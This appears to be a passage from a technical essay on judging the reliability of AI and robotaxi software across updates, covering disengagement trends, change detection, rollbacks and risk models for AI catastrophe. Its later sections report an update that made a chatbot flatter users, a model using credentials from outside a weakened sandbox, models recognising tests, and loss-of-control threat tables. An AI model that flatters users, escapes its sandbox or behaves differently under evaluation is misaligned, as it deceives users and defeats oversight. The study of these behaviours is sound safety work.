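Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, had analysed the same reports in more detail, using the date of each disengagement and the mileage of each car. They also found improvement at Cruise and Pony AI and a constant rate at Zoox, but they counted Waymo as improving too, from about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. They found no sign that some cars were more prone to disengagements than others. Their check would not reveal whether whole months were unusual, for example because the fleet had moved to harder routes, which is one of the explanations Pan and colleagues suggest for the extra variance. Waymo's rate may well have fallen, but the evidence is weaker than the fitted curve suggests.

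Pony AI's curve also calls for caution. It falls a hundredfold, from about 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 0.1, but all the events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day.

Hong and colleagues tried three standard curves from software engineering. One of them, the Musa-Okumoto model, has the rate

λ(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

which can fall or stay level but can never rise. The other two, the Gompertz and Weibull models, can rise for a while, but both eventually fall towards zero because they assume a limited total number of failures. That is reasonable for a program with a fixed stock of bugs that its developers remove one by one. Retraining can add to the stock, and a curve that has to come down in the end will treat the additions as a temporary setback. Hong and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve whose rate can rise and fall repeatedly. It fitted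 the data better for every company except Zoox, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

The public data can't show which updates helped. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, list the contents of the data set: company, vehicle, date, month and mileage, but no software version. If companies recorded the version, an analyst could let the rate jump at each update:

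rate = e^(α + βt + δ_v)

where δ_v is the jump for version v. But only the miles driven by version v provide evidence about δ_v, so a new version's jump would be almost unknown when it entered service.

### A classifier retrained under attack

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) also tested growth models on a system whose retraining they controlled. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, they trained an image classifier and then attacked it with pictures that contained small, deliberately misleading changes. They counted its mistakes, retrained it on data that included the attack images, and attacked it again. Zheng and colleagues, who describe the experiment in detail, give 30 as a typical number of rounds. The classifier's accuracy fell at first, then recovered and improved.

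Models that took account of the conditions in each round, such as the strength of the attack and the learning rate used in retraining, tracked the mistakes more accurately than models that used only the passage of time. Faddi and colleagues also modelled accuracy directly:

accuracy this round = accuracy last round + change predicted from the conditions

This suits retraining better than a growth curve because the predicted change can be negative.

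This was an easy test of the forecasts, though. The researchers estimated the growth models from 90% of the data and predicted the remaining 10%, about three rounds out of 30. They also used the same two attack methods throughout, so the later rounds resembled the earlier ones by design. Outside a laboratory, an update may come with a new kind of training data or a new group of users whose effect nobody has measured.

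### Why a falling trend does not clear the latest update

Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' past errors. They recommend such forecasts for planning road tests but argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

Their first objection is that disengagements are not accidents. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have driven safely, or because the ride is uncomfortable. A dangerous situation may also end well without the driver or the car detecting it. The count therefore depends on the driver as well as the car. As a car improves, its driver may pay less attention or trust it more, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers catch fewer of the car's mistakes. A company judged on disengagements also has a reason to reduce them in ways that don't make the car safer.

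Their other objection applies even to a perfect measure of danger. The average can fall even if some updates made the car worse. The forecast matters most just after a release, when it contains no information about the new version. If the update has made the car much worse, the forecast stays the same until failures start to occur.

Cruise would have needed several months of driving to be sure that an update had doubled its disengagement rate. Its cars averaged about 53,000 miles a month, and the rate at the end of the study was about 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which works out to 2.7 in a typical month. Doubling the rate would have raised the expected number to 5.3, but about one month in seven would have had five or more even without any change. A change in the rate of serious accidents would take longer still to detect, because they are far rarer than disengagements.

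### Using the trend as a prior

Zhao and colleagues accept that a trend could still supply a prior belief. If a growth model gives a 90% probability that the next version will meet its goal, and the model's forecasts have proved reliable, the assessor could use 90% as the prior confidence θ in the conservative Bayesian method. Any further confidence would have to come from testing the new version as usual.

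The model needs a credible series of hazardous events. Accidents are too rare to show a trend, so engineers would have to remove the harmless cases from the disengagement log and add the hazardous events that nobody reported.

The forecasts also have to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 90% probability should happen about 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have rarely checked this at high levels of confidence. By the 3/p rule, it takes about 30 correct forecasts in a row to show with 95% confidence that "90%" forecasts are wrong no more than a tenth of the time. A team that updates monthly could collect that many in two and a half years, but "99%" forecasts would require about 300, which would take 25 years. To score each forecast, the team also has to find out how often that version failed, which it usually can't do when failures are rare.

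### How long a bad update can stay hidden

How long it takes to notice a bad update depends mainly on how rare the failures are. Suppose a service handles 100,000 demands a day and an update makes its failures ten times as common.

If the rate rises from 1 to 10 per million, the service goes from one failure every ten days to one a day. The team can expect to see three failures in the first three days. An unchanged version would produce three or more in only about 1 in 280 three-day periods, so the team has good reason to act within days.

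If the rate instead rises from 1 to 10 per 100 million, the new version takes an average of 100 days to fail for the first time. If the developers replace it after six weeks, there is a 66% chance that it will never have failed, even though its failure rate is ten times its predecessor's.

Smaller changes are harder to detect at any level. If the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 per million, the team can expect six failures in 30 days instead of three, but an unchanged version would also produce six or more in about one month out of twelve.

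### Raising an alarm

A team that checks its failure count every day will sooner or later see a bad run by chance. Methods of sequential change detection set the alarm so that false alarms are acceptably rare however often the team looks. A standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. For a rise from 1 to 10 failures per million, the team updates a score each day:

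new score = max(0, old score + 2.3 × failures today − 0.9)

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, because the team is looking for a tenfold rise. The 0.9 is the difference between the one failure a day expected from a bad version and the 0.1 expected from a normal one. The score stays at or near zero most of the time with a normal version and climbs by 1.4 a day on average with a bad one.

If the team raises the alarm when the score reaches 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, false alarms will be at least 1,000 days apart on average, and the alarm for a real tenfold rise will come after five or six days. For the rise from 1 to 10 failures per 100 million, a team that accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days can raise the alarm at the first failure, but that failure will still take 100 days on average to occur.

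The floor at zero is useful for a system that is updated often. Without it, several years of good results from earlier versions would push the score far below zero, and failures after a bad update would have to offset all of those results before anyone noticed the problem.

Clustered failures can set off the alarm even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. A team whose counts vary twice as much as expected, as Waymo's did, needs a higher threshold, which makes the delay longer. Pan and colleagues advise choosing the method based on the consequences of false alarms and late alarms.

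### Near misses and late reports

The team can shorten the wait by counting a more common event, such as near misses. If the service has 1,000 near misses for every severe failure, and severe failures rise from 1 to 10 per 100 million, near misses should rise from one a day to ten a day, which the team would see almost at once. But an update can change this ratio, just as it can change the ratio of deaths to crashes. A new version might have fewer near misses because it drives more smoothly or because it no longer detects danger, so a decrease is weak evidence that severe failures have become rarer.

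The other common problem is that nobody knows right away whether an outcome was a failure. A customer may discover a billing error only when the next statement arrives, and a diagnosis may take months to confirm. Feng's proposed approval method assumes that every case in each batch of monitoring data has a correct label, but Feng acknowledges that such labels are not always easy to get.

When failures are reported late, new versions look more reliable than they are. Suppose reporting delays average 30 days and follow an exponential distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. Two weeks after a version enters service, only about 20% of its failures so far will have been reported, so it will seem about five times as reliable as it is. Evaluators can correct for this by comparing versions at the same age, or by counting only demands old enough for most reports to have arrived,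 but both methods delay any warning about a new version.

Some failures never get a label. Zhao notes that user feedback is selective, so the reported share may depend on the type of failure. If users report one failure in five, an alarm that depends on their reports takes about five times as long to go off as it would if they reported every failure. An update that makes wrong answers more convincing could lower that share further, so the recorded failure rate could fall even as the true rate rose. Having experts review a random sample of conversations each week avoids this bias, but a sample of a few hundred will contain few rare failures.

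A team can also monitor the incoming demands, without labelling them, to see whether their mix has moved outside the limits of the claim. This monitoring can't show that retraining has made the model worse, because that can happen while the demands stay the same.

### Retesting and rolling back

Monitoring is useful only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to an alarm. Zhao suggests light monitoring between fuller acceptance tests, because few teams have the resources to run a full test for every release, and a new acceptance test after any material change. Sensible triggers for a new test include a CUSUM alarm, a single failure above a stated severity, and a shift in the mix of demands beyond the claim's limits. Pan and colleagues would match the response to the severity of the risk. The mildest response is extra logging, followed by pausing the system or requiring human confirmation,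 and the strongest is blocking an action or isolating the system.

Rolling back means returning the previous version to service. Its advantage over every other repair is that the old version already has a field record. The old version's failure bound still holds if the mix of demands and the surrounding software haven't changed, whereas a corrected version is another update, and the assessor has to work out how much of the earlier evidence applies to it. But rolling back also restores any faults the update was meant to fix, and it may not undo everything the bad version did. For example, an AI agent that keeps notes between tasks may leave false notes for the old version to read, so Pan and colleagues want recovery plans to cover stored information too.

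Starting an update on a small share of traffic limits the damage because fewer failures happen during fixed delays, such as the wait for a failure report. If a version fails once a day at full traffic and every report takes 30 days, about 30 failures happen between the first failure and the first report. At a tenth of the traffic, about three do. The smaller share does not reduce the number of failures needed to trigger a statistical alarm, and at a tenth of the traffic those failures take ten times as long to arrive.

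### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, including when they expressed doubts, anger or risky plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

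According to the account OpenAI published on May 2, the update's scores on the company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

OpenAI also partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it concluded had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. People often like being agreed with, so monitoring only those ratings might well have missed the problem. It was noticed within days because it was common, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and many of them complained in public. A failure in one conversation in ten million would have attracted much less attention.

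### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 robotaxis because they did not always stop for school buses letting children on or off with red lights flashing, as drivers in the United States must. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recall document, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, covers software from the August 20, 2025 release up to, but not including, the November 5 release. Because the range begins with the August 20 release, that release probably introduced the fault or made it worse. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, for an earlier recall over collisions with gates and chains, covers all software before the November 7, 2024 release, which suggests that many versions shared the fault.

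The fault reached the road in the August release, whatever tests that release had passed. The recall document's chronology begins with an event that Waymo found through field monitoring on September 22, 33 days after the release. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

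The events that followed show how hard it is to tell from field records whether a repair has worked. On November 5, Waymo assured the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), that updates were in place. In its November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo told the district on November 17 that software updates had fixed the issue, but received its 20th citation of the school year on December 1. Waymo announced the recall a few days later, saying that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to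 fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

By mid-January 2026, the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more since the letter, in roughly five school weeks excluding holidays. At the earlier pace, the district would have expected seven or eight, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The count therefore gives little sign that the fix worked, but it doesn't show that the fix failed. Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Waymo and the district could both be right, because the district's count doesn't include how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. If the cars were meeting twice as many by January, the same number of violations would mean that the failure rate had halved.

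At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On January 12, a Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

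The software had stopped correctly that morning and the remote assistant made the mistake, so in fault-tree terms the car failed through a different cut set. An update that makes a car ask for help more often can reduce the software's errors but send more questions to people who sometimes answer wrongly. A weekly total of violations can't separate these causes, so the log has to record the software version, the question and the answer for each event.

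### Crash statistics that pool versions

In the same statement to The Independent, Waymo said that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. This is consistent with the school-bus record, because passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash, and the comparison averages over many software versions.

Robotaxi safety studies generally pool miles across software versions. The independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles pooled about 50 million Waymo miles, and Waymo's running total pools 271 million. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers pooled 56.7 million miles driven through January of that year. More than half of those miles came before the November 2024 release, so the cars were running software that Waymo later recalled over the collisions with gates and chains.

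The pooled rate is an average weighted by mileage:

pooled rate = Σ (miles of version v × crash rate of version v) / total miles

This fairly measures how safe the service has been, updates included. It reflects the company's software, approval process and speed in fixing problems, and a city deciding whether to let the company operate may care most about that overall record. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of the version now on the road.

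Suppose earlier versions drove 261 million of the 271 million miles with 1.28 crashes per million, and the newest version drove the other 10 million at twice that rate. The pooled rate rises only from 1.28 to 1.33, which looks like ordinary variation. But the newest version has had about 26 crashes, where earlier versions would have had about 13 over the same distance. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 500 times. If a company published miles and crashes for each release, outsiders could see such a change.

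## Putting numbers on AI failures that have not yet happened

Robotaxis crash often enough that a city can learn something from their crash rate, even when the rate pools many software versions. Nobody has such a rate for AI systems that escape human control or help someone kill thousands of people, because these events have not happened. Developers also replace their leading models every few months.

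The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the next model won't cause one. Suppose developers have released 20 leading models without a catastrophe. If the models were interchangeable, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe would be about 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). But developers design each model to do things its predecessors could not, so even that bound doesn't hold.

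The probability of an AI failure that has never happened expresses how strongly someone believes, given the evidence, that it will happen, because there is no frequency to measure. Paté-Cornell considers this the right kind of probability for events that have never occurred. The analyst breaks the event into steps that people know something about, and judges how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. The analyst still uses a fault tree, but expert judgement replaces many of the component records.

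The estimate also needs a stated period. "A 10% chance of losing control" could refer to one model's time in service, one year, or every model built this century.

### A fault tree without probabilities

An early fault tree for an AI catastrophe comes from Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They imagined that people build a "seed AI", which improves its own hardware or software until it is far more intelligent than humans in every respect. It then gains enough power to dominate the world and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

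- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

An AND gate joins the conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. Containment, for example, could mean restricting the AI to answering questions, or using other AIs to stop it from gaining power.

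Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many of the inputs were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. The result would also have been very sensitive to those estimates. If each of the six conditions has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 1.6%, but if each has a 90% chance, it is 53%. Both calculations assume the conditions are independent, which is doubtful. An AI capable enough to break out of containment may also be good at hiding unsafe goals, so those two safeguards could easily fail together.

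A new model can change some of these conditions but not others. A release cannot change whether superintelligence is possible, although it may change what people believe about it. Containment that held for one model may fail for the next. Barrett and Baum expected their tree to evolve and suggested using it to choose which warning signs to monitor, but they set no rule for when to revise it.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

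*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI system by what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to and what it could affect. It uses these categories because a neural network has no parts comparable to a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers, which have known failure rates. Assessors take each item in turn, imagine it at its highest plausible level and look for ways it could lead to harm, whether through competence, as in a well-planned cyberattack, or through mistakes.

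The assessors then write each route to harm as a chain of steps. A simple chain is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

where the vertical bar means "given". Test results can inform individual steps. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, for example, the assessors can use that as partial evidence for the step in which a criminal gets past it.

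Assessors assign the result to one of nine likelihood levels. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. They also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card shows the highest risk level in each area. If members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team keeps the highest estimate.

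Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 1% chance that the misuse causes harm. Multiplied together, these put the overall chance of harm at 1 in 10,000. If tests show that the next version definitely has the capability, the overall chance rises to 1 in 1,000, even though criminals and defences haven't changed.

The bands are no more precise than the evidence supports, but they can hide the effect of an update. The top eight likelihood levels cover twelve powers of ten, so the average level spans a factor of about 30, and a new version could triple the risk without changing its level. The report card can also leave out the effect of new routes to harm, because it shows the highest risk level and not the total. If an update adds ten routes that are each as likely as the worst existing one, the total risk could rise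 elevenfold while the highest level stays the same. The method also produces a table that counts the scenarios at each level, and a reviewer comparing two versions should check whether those counts have grown.

Wisakanto and colleagues say the organisation should define in advance what triggers a repeat assessment, such as a major model update, a newly discovered exploit or a scheduled review, and put someone in charge of starting it. A sudden jump in a measured risk indicator, such as the model's ability to deceive, can also be a trigger. The organisation still has to decide which updates are major, and even a small fine-tune can matter if it weakens a refusal that one of the chains relied on.

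### Attack scenarios and expert judgement

Jackson and colleagues compare two other methods, both of which members of their own group helped to develop. The first, by Murray and colleagues, estimates the expected damage from a type of attack:

expected damage per year = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

Analysts use historical data to estimate the damage without AI. Experts then judge how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each input to that estimate. The analysts turn these judgements into probability distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from them. A companion study applied the method to cyberattacks, using two benchmarks of hacking skill.

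Small improvements at each step of an attack can greatly increase the number of attacks that succeed. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year at an attack with five steps, and each step succeeds half the time. About 3.1% of the attempts succeed, or six a year. If a new model raises the success rate of each step to 60%, about 7.8% succeed, or nearly 16 a year. If the model also makes attacks easier and the number of attempts doubles as a result, about 31 succeed a year, roughly five times as many as before the new model.

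Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts can't tell whether a new model makes each step 40% or 60% likely to succeed. The average chance of a successful attack is 3.1% if the five uncertainties are independent, but 4.4% if the steps are either all 40% or all 60% likely to succeed. Modelling every link between inputs is laborious, because five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45.

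The second method uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit. The network can include defences, but the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others like it needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't represent a loop in which attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

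In both methods, a new AI model changes the capability estimates and may change who attacks and how well defenders respond. The simplest way to update the first method would be to enter the new model's benchmark score. This works only if the experts' judgement about what a score means still applies, and it stops working once models score near 100%, because the score can then hardly rise even if the capability does.

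Some analysts have used language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Using a model this way can also create the changing-judge problem described earlier. If a developer updates the model used as the expert, the estimated risk could change even though the assessed system has not.

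### A bowtie for loss of control

A bowtie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and barriers on the right are meant to limit the damage. A June 2026 study used this layout to estimate the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It multiplied the probability of each of six threats by the probabilities that the barriers against it fail, then added the results. The last column of the table shows this product, calculated from the study's central values.

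| Threat | Starting probability | Probability that each barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeatedly improves itself | 15% | sandboxing 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | safety audits 50%, international rules 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| AI pretends to share human goals | 20% | training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
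| AI's values can no longer be changed | 12% | oversight procedures 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off switches | 14% | hardware failsafe 65%, spare off switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
| People misuse an obedient AI | 10% | access controls 45%, international rules 55% | 2.5% |

The unrounded contributions add up to 12.4%. To allow for uncertainty, the study gave each input a triangular distribution with a lowest, most likely and highest value. For sandboxing, which means running the AI in a closed environment, these were 50%, 60% and 70%. A simulation of 1,000 runs gave a median probability of 12.8%, and 90% of the results were between 11.3% and 14.4%.

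That range is far too narrow. The simulation drew every input independently, so high values for some inputs usually cancelled low values for others. The same formula gives 4.3% with every input at its lowest value and 30% with every input at its highest. Those extremes are unlikely if the inputs are independent, but the same optimism or pessimism could easily affect all of them.

The study also assumed that barriers fail independently, but an AI that can deceive its monitors might well get past several at once. If the barriers against each threat fail together as often as their individual probabilities allow, the central values give a total of up to 38%.

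The inputs are weakly supported. For example, the range for sandboxing relies partly on informal experiments in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. According to the study's appendix, no source directly gives the ranges for many of the barriers, and these were inferred from general statements about how hard AI is to control.

The study's other main result is an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. The formula behind this figure multiplies severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control, but the study describes the result as the severity if control is lost. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds six consequences together. The low score therefore doesn't support the study's suggestion that the barriers on the right would work in most cases after control is lost.

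Updating an AI system could change almost every probability in the table. The study notes that sandboxing becomes less effective as AI becomes more capable, yet it uses one range for the whole period to 2070. If a new leading model appears every four months, that period will include about 130 of them. A 12.8% risk spread evenly across those models would be about 1 in 1,000 for each, but nobody has reason to think the risk is spread evenly. The study recommends regular rounds of expert judgement but does not say which events should trigger a round.

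### When to redo the estimate

Jackson and colleagues also report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these problems. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but AI risk models have no comparable records because the catastrophes they cover have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. The experts did not settle how much checking is enough to justify using an AI risk model.

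The participants suggested some partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones affect the result, and check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the estimates. These checks measure a risk model's stability, not its accuracy. Experiments can test individual steps. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much better they do at a set task, and compare the improvement with the experts' estimate. A new AI model would require new experiments, but perhaps only for the steps it is likely to affect.

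The difference AI makes will get harder to measure. As attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see, fewer attacks without AI will be left to serve as a baseline.

Participants also wanted analysts to record the assumptions, evidence and confidence behind each input. When a new model appears, the analysts could then see which inputs need another look. The group did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but generally thought that new evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed schedule was not enough. Plausible triggers include:

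- the release of a significantly more capable model
- a new kind of attack
- the results of a new capability test
- the failure of a core assumption

Retraining can make a model more likely to misuse its abilities without changing the abilities themselves. Most of these triggers would miss such an update, so a list of triggers should also include changes in measured behaviour. Participants also worried that the people who build risk models and test AI systems lack the resources to keep up.

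The European Union's AI Act has an accompanying Code of Practice. According to Jackson and colleagues, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models who sign it are already expected to both model and estimate systemic risks. They are supposed to use "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define these, and experts disagree about what they are. Two developers could therefore follow the Code using very different calculations, which would make their results hard to compare. California's law on advanced AI is more specific about the outcome, covering risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Such an outcome could serve as the top event of a fault tree, but analysts would still have to find the probabilities.

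### Unsafe behaviour can change quickly between versions

Developers can measure some behaviour that might precede a catastrophe, and recent results show how quickly it can change. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 ("Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior", November 2026).

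If an estimate multiplied several probabilities and one of them was this escape rate, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 would cut the result to less than a twelfth of its previous value. An estimate still based on Mythos 5 would be much too high, but a later update could raise the rate again. Neither rate measures how often the models escape in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox.

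The lower rate is also hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

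A short calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test. Then

measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and misbehaves in 3.1% of all test cases. It might misbehave 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. But if it never misbehaves when it suspects one, it must misbehave in 3.1/4, or about 78%, of the remaining cases. The test results alone can't distinguish these possibilities. If the model suspected a test in only half the cases, its rate in the other half could be at most 6.2%.

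The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, so 78% is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. A model may also consider the possibility that it is being tested and behave no differently. Still, the usual rules for test length assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it would in the same situation in real use, as a valve or a simple obstacle detector does. For a model that can recognise tests, more test cases of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty about its behaviour in tests but might reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. Testers would need cases that the model can't distinguish from real work, or evidence from monitored use.

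### When low risk depends on limited ability

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The evaluation group METR reviewed this claim in "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" (October 2026). It agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because their training or Anthropic's safeguards had made them safe. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

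A simple chain of probabilities shows how much depends on that reason:

P(catastrophe) = P(model is able to cause it) × P(it tries | able) × P(safeguards fail | it tries)

Suppose the evidence limits the first probability to at most 1 in 1,000 but barely constrains the other two. The product still can't exceed 1 in 1,000, because neither of the other two can exceed 1. If the next model has an even chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the same argument only limits the product to 1 in 2. The developer would then need good evidence about the model's goals or the safeguards, the areas where METR found the report weakest.

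Evidence that an AI model has limited ability is unusually hard to apply to the next version, because developers of leading models are trying to make each one more capable. No assessor can be confident that the next model will be no more capable than the last, whereas an assessor of driving software might be able to argue that an update probably did no harm. The models covered by METR's review were already three months old when METR published it. The following month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from it as low too.

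### Whether the numbers are worth having

The case for using numbers anyway is that people have to make decisions about these risks, and numbers make their judgements explicit. Paté-Cornell argues that words such as "small" don't let people compare risks rationally and usually hide the dependence between failures. Analysts can also revise a numerical analysis as information improves.

Her main example is a study of the Space Shuttle's heat shield of about 25,000 tiles. The analysts mapped the heat, the debris, the aerodynamic forces and the vulnerability of the equipment beneath the tiles. They identified the most critical tiles and estimated that tile failure would destroy the shuttle on about 1 in 1,000 missions, roughly a tenth of the total risk. One reviewer rejected the study because it was not based on "data", by which he meant missions lost through tile failure. In 2003, a piece of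 insulation from the external tank struck Columbia's left wing during launch, and the damage led to the deaths of everyone on board. The analysts had considered improving that insulation, but NASA had not done so.

The shuttle example supports estimating the probability of a catastrophe before the first one happens, but it gives weaker support to the AI estimates. The shuttle's analysts had debris records from about 30 flights and knew how heat affects aluminium. Nobody has similar records of how often an advanced AI gets past an off switch, and any records from current models might not apply to later ones.

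Sceptics at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that detailed models can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. The bowtie study is a clear example, because its simulation made the result look more certain without adding any evidence about AI. Its 90% range is about 3 percentage points wide, while one of the expert surveys it cites gives a range from 10% to 80%.

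Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that this argument only counts against careless ranges. They could use broad bands, as Wisakanto and colleagues do, or estimate to the nearest power of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart and that their results may not be perfectly reproducible, but they think a documented estimate is still a better basis for decisions than calling a catastrophe "plausible".

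The ranking of risks may also be more reliable than the numbers. When Paté-Cornell and colleagues studied anaesthesia accidents, hospitals were most worried about drug and alcohol abuse by anaesthetists. The analysis found that ordinary distraction and incompetence mattered more, and that regular recertification would reduce patient risk by 23% to 29%, compared with 6% for limiting time on duty. Similarly, some participants in the AI workshop thought it could be useful if different models identified the same safeguards as most helpful, even if their absolute estimates differed.

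But a barrier's ranking can also depend on how someone drew the diagram. In the bowtie study, varying the reliability of alignment techniques changed the total risk by about 10.5%, more than any other group of barriers it tested. Varying the reliability of access controls changed it by only about 4%. Much of this difference arises because alignment techniques appear under three threats and access controls under one. Limits on computing power also appear under three threats, but the study didn't test them as a group. Using the study's own inputs, they would change the total by about 12% and rank first. Agreement between several models would be more convincing, but only if the models didn't all take their inputs from the same few experts.

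Advocates of numbers also disagree about how cautious estimates should be. Wisakanto and colleagues keep a team's highest estimate to avoid understating a risk. Paté-Cornell objects to deliberately "conservative" estimates because they are false and lead to wrong decisions, and would leave caution to the person making the decision. The highest estimate makes sense for deciding whether one model is too dangerous to release, but it is a poor way to compare two versions, because a single pessimistic assessor who joins between the two assessments could make the new model look riskier. The team can avoid this by having the same people reassess both versions and by recording every estimate as well as the highest.
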